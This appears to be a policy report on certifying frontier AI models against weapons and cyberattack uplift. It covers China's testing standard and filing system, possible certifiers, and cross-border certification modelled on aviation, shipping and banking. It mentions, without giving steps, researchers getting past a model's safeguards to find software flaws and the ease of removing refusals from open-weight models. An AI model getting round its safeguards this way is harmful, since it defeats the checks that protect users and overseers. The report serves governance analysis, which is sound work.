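The tests come from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing system, so developers have good reason to follow it.

The developer writes three sets of questions. The first has at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk. People grade the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000, software grades its answers to a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The other two sets have at least 500 questions each. The second contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. The third contains questions the model should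 answer, which must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300. The third set stops developers from passing by making the model refuse everything.

The standard specifies a minimum number of questions for each type of risk in the largest set:

| Group of risks | Types of risk | Minimum number of questions |
|---|---|---|
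| Violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and obscenity | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as defamation | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 |
| CBRN weapons or cyberattacks | 0 | 0 |

Three quarters of the questions that the standard allocates concern political and social content or discrimination. The developer chooses how to use the 870 questions that the standard doesn't allocate. It could put weapons questions under terrorism, national security or "other content prohibited by laws", but it doesn't have to write any.

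Even if a conscientious developer includes questions about weapons, they might not affect the result. Suppose 20 of the 500 questions that a model should refuse are about weapons. A sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. The model can answer up to 15 questions in the sample and still pass, so it could pass even if it answered all 12 about weapons. A single pass mark for all topics is reasonable for offensive remarks, where a few failures do limited harm, but weapons would need a separate one.

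The tests also measure whether a model refuses, not how much it could help. The standard applies the 90% rule to the model's raw output, so a developer can't pass that part with an outside filter. But the model keeps its refusal training, and the standard sets no minimum time for trying to get round it. A filing could therefore support at most a weak claim about safeguards. The standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, and it doesn't appear to require new questions for the formal assessment.

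### Weapons in the guidance

China's testing rules used to mention weapons. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, told developers in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) to pay attention to the risk that people might use AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test to this instruction, and the current standard, which succeeded that document in 2025, leaves the instruction out.

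Non-binding guidance has moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025 TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which warns that extremists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see the framework as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, quoted by China Daily, called the framework a "major leap" because its main aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control.

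Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that models have begun to improve themselves. This version isn't binding either. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told CCTV News (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when judging a company. That gives the framework some force, but it doesn't require developers to test for CBRN uplift or report the results.

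Most of the binding rules and enforcement in 2026 have concerned subjects other than weapons assistance. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement mainly to rules on labelling AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors. The government has also banned AI companions for minors. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) describes a state-led safety benchmark for large models that covers problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but the clause adds no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI.

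There are signs that this could change. In September, AI Safety in China (2026) reported in its 28th brief that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of AI in biology and of losing control of AI. An earlier government white paper on arms control was much narrower. The newsletter pointed out that it mentioned AI and dual-use chemicals but no other way AI could help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

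### Who could test for uplift?

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's technical arm, the Data and Technology Support Centre, told CCTV News (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional testing of safety guardrails, as well as checks for poisoned training data and for backdoors in open-source components. Foreign critics have made much the same point. In the same CCTV report, Li Yangchun of the state-run Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Both men are probably right, since a system can have all three layers on paper without anyone regularly testing guardrails.

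China's nominal counterpart to AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. It gives foreign institutes a point of contact, but it has no power over developers and no large testing team of its own.

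The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has done the most relevant testing. In July 2025, its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) evaluated recent models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, where red means developers should stop. No model reached red, and none reached yellow for cyberattacks. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.

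This was a serious attempt at the kind of assessment a certifier would need, but the models are now well out of date. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added harder cyber scenarios but covered only five kinds of risk, which didn't include biological or chemical weapons. The laboratory also builds its own models, so as a certifier it would be judging itself and its competitors.

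Other Chinese bodies have relevant skills. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, presents a set of tests for frontier risks. According to AI Safety in China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, tested coding models and found that most didn't have enough safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

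Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform for frontier models. In August 2026 it reported that the platform's risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold (AI Safety in China). The filing system has no equivalent threshold, so such a score wouldn't by itself stop a model from being filed. Concordia is outside the government, which helps its credibility, but it also advises developers. In November it published a framework with the Chinese company Z.ai on managing the risks of open models. If it then certified Z.ai's safeguards, it would face the self-review threat that auditors try to avoid.

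### Power over companies, dependence on the Party

The Chinese system does worst on independence, one of the four tests for a certifier. The CAC is the same organisation as the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and its website carries both names. No law protects the CAC's head from the Party leadership, and no court or legislature could realistically stop that leadership from changing a finding.

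The CAC has shown some independence from companies. In 2021 it had Chinese app stores remove the ride-hailing company Didi's apps days after Didi listed its shares in New York, and a year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion. Few Western regulators have been as harsh towards a national champion. Foreign governments can reasonably believe that the CAC would stop a Chinese model if the leadership wanted it stopped, but they can't know whether it would tell them about a dangerous model that the leadership wanted to keep.

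The state also spends heavily on the industry. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2026) invited companies to apply for vouchers that subsidise computing power, the use of other firms' models and the purchase of training data. In 2025, funds linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Z.ai. Framework 3.0 describes promoting innovation as the first priority.

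The first stage of review has a conflict of interest because the local cyberspace office handles the application, and local governments want successful AI companies. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) advertises that the city has more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total. If a city presents filings as an economic achievement, its reviewers have a reason to approve them. National reviewers should catch some of this leniency, but they get their first information from the local office.

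Developers including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard, along with universities and state bodies. This is common in other countries too, and the companies know things about testing that officials don't. But with so many developers involved, a strict weapons test would probably meet resistance.

### Access stops at the public service

Developers must cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give regulators "necessary technical, data, and other supports". Unlike the European rules, the Measures don't mention model weights or versions without refusal training. This omission probably matters less in China, where a company would find it very hard to refuse an official request.

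The bigger gap is that the rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a developer needn't file a model that it uses only internally or sells only abroad. It's also unclear whether publishing a model's weights counts as a "service." When a company such as DeepSeek releases a model, its filing covers the chatbot it runs in China, but people anywhere can download the weights and train the model to stop refusing requests. The 2024 document did require companies that built services on another firm's foundation model to use a filed one. This gave developers of open models a reason to file, but it didn't make downloaded copies any safer.

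Many of China's best models are open, so this gap is more serious for an uplift ban than it would be in the United States. Z.ai has started to address it voluntarily. It released GLM-5.3 in stages, and its joint framework with Concordia, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), is specifically about models with downloadable weights. It is uncertain whether other developers will follow. According to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, foreign observers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July had the impression that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. Several people they spoke to argued that American limits on computing power can undermine safety.

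If that impression is right, rules matter even more in China than elsewhere, because developers will mostly do what the filing requires. But in a note on their English version of the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology write that its stricter parts may be hard to enforce because competition is fierce and companies update their models quickly.

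### Approvals without results

The CAC regularly publishes the names of services that have completed filing, but not their test scores or the applications that failed. The Measures also require everyone involved in an assessment to protect state and commercial secrets, and Chinese officials have wide discretion over what counts as a state secret. A tester who told a foreign colleague that a leading model gave real help with a nerve agent would be taking a serious personal risk.

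Chinese institutions do publish some unwelcome results, such as the findings on coding models and on biology. But those were research findings about models in general and had no legal consequences, so they don't show that the CAC would publish a finding that China had breached a treaty.

### What it would take

Much of the existing system would help enforce an uplift ban. Developers already submit test results before launch, watch for users who keep entering illegal requests, and report illegal activity to the authorities. China also has nuclear weapons designers who could check a model's answers about warheads.

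TC260 could add CBRN and cyber sections to the standard, each with its own pass mark and secret questions written by state testers. Extending the filing duty to internal models and published weights would require amending the Measures. The government can do that quickly, since the original Measures went from public draft to final text in three months.

Laboratory trials would take longer, and the CAC would have to concentrate on a few dozen of the most capable models instead of treating them like the other 1,200 services. It would also have to start publishing the weapons test results, including failures. If it announced that it had held back a leading Chinese model because of those results, foreign governments would have their first real evidence that it was willing to report unfavorable findings.

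## Which state should certify a model from a multinational developer?

The developer's home state should normally lead the certification, because it can make the developer cooperate, but other states need a right to have the model retested. In 2026 the US government twice used its power over American developers to restrict foreign access to new models. The second time, it targeted the access that AISI's testing depends on.

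### Five links between a model and a state

Most frontier developers work in several countries, so a ban on AI weapons assistance would need a rule for which state certifies each model. Suppose a company headquartered in California designs a new model in its London laboratory and trains it in a rented data centre in the United Arab Emirates. It then runs the model on servers in Ireland and Singapore and sells access worldwide, including in Brazil. The certifying state would differ depending on whether the rule went by headquarters, design, training, hosting or sales.

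| The certifier is the state where... | In the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| the developer has its headquarters | United States | It usually gains most from clearing the model |
| the laboratory built the model | Britain | Teams in several countries often share the work |
| a data centre trained the model | United Arab Emirates | The developer can pick a site with lenient testers |
| servers hold the weights | Ireland and Singapore | The developer can copy the weights elsewhere within hours |
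| people use the model | Brazil and every other market | Most of these states have no testers |

Headquarters are the easiest link to identify, but companies can move them. In 2025 Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore. The advantage of using the training site is that large data centres are hard to hide and inspectors there could record a model's digital fingerprint as soon as training ends. But the state that hosts the data centre may know nothing else about the model.

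The last two rules deal with different dangers because, as Just Security points out, a foreign adversary can get useful answers from a model without obtaining its weights. The state that hosts the servers is best placed to prevent theft of the weights, while misuse can harm any country where people can reach the model.

Open models need a further rule for modified copies. EU guidelines suggest treating a company that modifies a model as its new developer if the changes take more than a third of the computing used to train the original. That threshold is far too high for a ban on weapons assistance, since removing a model's refusals takes very little computing. A better rule would make anyone who publishes a version with weaker safeguards accountable for it in their own state.

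### The June ban on foreign users

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

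Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

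American organisations got Mythos 5 back while foreign partners had to wait. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to the German broadcaster DW.

The order sorted people by nationality, which matches none of the five rules in the table. It would have been very awkward for a foreign certifier, because nearly all its testers would be foreign nationals. As worded, the order would have stopped AISI's foreign staff from using Fable 5 even through an ordinary customer account. CAISI could still test the models, and its researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong, according to Anthropic. During those weeks, other governments had to take the American assessment on trust.

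The order's legal basis is doubtful. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out that when a foreigner uses a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country, so export law may not apply. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

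### AISI loses its early access

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The model has relaxed safeguards, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), so it is the kind a certifier would most want to see.

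The likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) relays the report in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* and adds that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official explained the request by saying "Because they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. The aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models.

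Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. Two days before Politico's report, it released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to these launches, but neither company has confirmed whether it withheld those models from AISI.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The Straits Times carried a Reuters story on the reversal, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but neither company nor the president's representatives had immediately commented. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without access matches the gap between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which was released almost six weeks before the reported reversal.

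AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account of the policy. American agencies may have finished with that model first. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the secret August framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Until someone publishes the framework, Britain can't know whether it could lose access again.

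Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the reported reversal also covered Google DeepMind, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If Butcher is right, the White House had kept the British government from testing models built by a company headquartered in London. Britain might therefore be unable to test the model in the invented example, even if the treaty made it the certifier.

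### What a home state can do to other certifiers

A developer's home state can delay testing by another state's certifier until the results are much less useful. AISI used to report flaws in Anthropic's safeguards while the company was still changing them, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. If AISI tests after release, it may find the same flaws, but people will already be using the model.

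The delay may also have weakened the testing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. Washington could therefore see foreign institutes that depend on early access as trying to govern American technology.

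The home state has a reasonable case for examining a new model first. If the model can break into government networks, the state needs time to fix them before more people learn how it does so. That justifies a short, fixed head start, but not an indefinite delay or barring all foreigners from examining the model.

Other states have some power, mainly because they can close their markets. This works poorly when a developer keeps its most dangerous model in its home country. The EU's powers over foreign developers generally depend on their selling or offering a model in the EU, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, although a thief who stole it in California could use it against a European hospital. The Next Web reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

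### Aviation's state of design

International aviation rules give the main responsibility for certification to the "state of design", which has jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for an aircraft's design. Its regulator approves each type of aircraft. The state where an airline registers a particular plane then issues that plane's certificate of airworthiness, usually relying on much of the design state's work. Afterwards, the state of registry makes sure that reports of faults reach the designer, and the state of design sends safety instructions to every state that has registered an aircraft of that type.

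Under this rule, the certifying state can differ from the owner's home state. The Canadian company Bombardier developed the airliner now called the Airbus A220. Airbus, a European company, owns most of the business that makes it, and a factory in Alabama assembles some of the planes, but Canada is still the state of design. By the same logic, Britain would certify the model in the example, as long as the London laboratory was really responsible for its design.

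Aviation's rule can lead everyone to rely on one regulator's mistake, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. It also assumes that the design state controls the designer, which is usually true of aircraft. But the reported interference with Google DeepMind suggests that an AI laboratory's parent company could take orders from a different government.

Still, aviation's system for sharing reports of faults is worth copying. If Brazil found a new way round a model's safeguards, it would tell the lead certifier, which would have to tell every other state where people use the model.

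### Shipping's flags and ports

A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it. That state, called the flag state, must inspect the ship and certify that it is safe. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define the term. In 1999 an international tribunal held that states can't use a weak link to challenge a ship's registration.

Shipowners can choose the country where they register their ships, and they look for low taxes, cheap crews and sometimes lenient inspections. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two fifths of the world's shipping capacity, though owners in other countries control most of those ships. AI developers could choose their certifier in the same way if a treaty let them qualify by opening an office or renting a data centre in the certifier's country.

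Port inspections are the main remedy. In 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil off Brittany. Four years later, 14 European countries agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. They publish white, grey and black lists of flags based on how often they detain each flag's ships, and they inspect ships more often if their flag has a poor record.

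The lists give flag states a reason to be stricter, since owners lose time in port when their ship's flag is rated badly. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been on the white list for years, so a popular open registry isn't necessarily a lax one. A similar record for AI certifiers could show how often a second test overturned their findings.

Port inspections can't catch ships that stay away, and many of the old tankers that carry Russian oil avoid European ports. Some also sail under false flags. Open models pose a similar problem, because people can run them outside any data centre known to inspectors. Inspectors could check a closed model at its data centre, much as they check a ship in port. Irish inspectors, for example, could check that the weights on a server in Dublin match the fingerprint on the American or British certificate, without repeating the weapons tests.

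### Banking's lead supervisor

An international bank has a home supervisor that watches the whole group, while host supervisors watch its local businesses. The supervisors of a large bank meet in a "college" to share information and plan joint work. In the EU, these supervisors have four months to agree on how much capital a group and its subsidiaries need. If they disagree, any of them can take the dispute to the European Banking Authority, whose decision binds them.

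Much of this system grew out of failures. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its holding company in Luxembourg and its main subsidiaries there and in the Cayman Islands, but it was really run from London. It did business in about 70 countries, and no supervisor was clearly responsible for all of it. Regulators set up a college of supervisors for BCCI in the late 1980s, but fraud at the bank continued until they closed it in July 1991.

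In 1992, banking supervisors agreed that every international bank must have a capable home supervisor for the whole group. A host state that thinks the home supervisor isn't good enough can restrict the bank or keep it out. In 1995 the EU also required banks to have their head office in the same state as their registered office. An AI treaty should have a similar rule, so that a developer can't register in one country to get a lenient certifier while its executives and engineers work in another.

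The home supervisor may also fail people abroad. Iceland supervised Landsbanki, which collected savings in Britain and the Netherlands through branches under the name Icesave. The bank collapsed in 2008 and Iceland's deposit insurance fund couldn't pay. The British and Dutch governments compensated more than 300,000 savers, and in 2013 a European court ruled that Iceland had not broken its obligations. Iceland had the power to supervise the bank but did not bear most of the cost of its failure. Similarly, a developer's home state might not bear most of the harm from a cyber tool that mainly threatens foreigners.

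### Four ways to divide the work

**The home state certifies alone.** This is the cheapest arrangement and involves the fewest copies of a dangerous model. Rasser proposes a similar arrangement among allies, who would recognise the evaluations of a stronger American agency. He argues that most allied institutes lack the access, computing power and cleared staff to test frontier models themselves. But he concedes that allies are trying to depend less on the United States because its export decisions have become unpredictable.

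Rasser proposes that states recognise each other's evaluations first and agree on common test standards later. That order seems wrong for an uplift ban, because British and American findings of no uplift could mean quite different things until states measure the same thing against the same threshold.

**Every host state certifies for itself.** This lets the countries at risk judge the risk, and a single captured institute can't clear a model for the world. But 20 institutes would need 20 rounds of testing, often with versions of the model that have no safeguards. They would also raise many false alarms. If each institute wrongly fails a compliant model 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 fails it is

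1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A developer might then skip the smaller markets, or press their governments to drop the tests.

**Several states certify jointly.** Britain and the United States have already tested models together, and a joint certificate would suit the invented model, which has an American owner and a British laboratory. Joint certification works less well between rivals. If every state must sign, any of them can block a rival's model to win a trade dispute. If a majority is enough, an outvoted state may ignore the result.

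**A lead certifier decides, and other states can challenge.** This seems the best option. It would keep the speed of a single certifier and give other states something better than lobbying when they doubt the result. It could work like this:

1. The state where the developer's senior managers actually work is the lead certifier. The developer can't change the lead for an existing model by moving its headquarters.
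2. If another state hosts the laboratory that designed the model, its certifier takes part in the tests from the start.
3. The lead has up to 30 days alone with the model. It then shares its finding and evidence with the other certifiers.
4. Any member state can challenge the finding within 14 days. It must give a reason, and it gets only a few challenges a year, so that it can't routinely delay a competitor's models.
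5. A certifier from a third state repeats the disputed tests at a secure site in the lead state.
6. If the lead state blocks the retest, the certificate lapses. Other states can then bar the model and stop recognising that state's certificates for new models.

A developer could sell a closed model during a challenge, since it could still withdraw the model, but it would have to wait before publishing an open model's weights. The length of the wait should also depend on how long the disputed test takes to repeat.

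In September, this system would have let the White House review Mythos 5.1 before Britain saw it, but not for almost six weeks. Anthropic would also have had to submit the model for certification even though only American organisations could use it.

The weak point is the penalty for refusing a retest. Britain relies heavily on American models and probably wouldn't bar them on its own. The threat would be much more credible if the EU, Japan, South Korea and Canada had to bar them too, because an American developer could hardly afford to lose all those markets. Even then, the penalty might not deter a government from refusing a retest of a model it kept for its own use.
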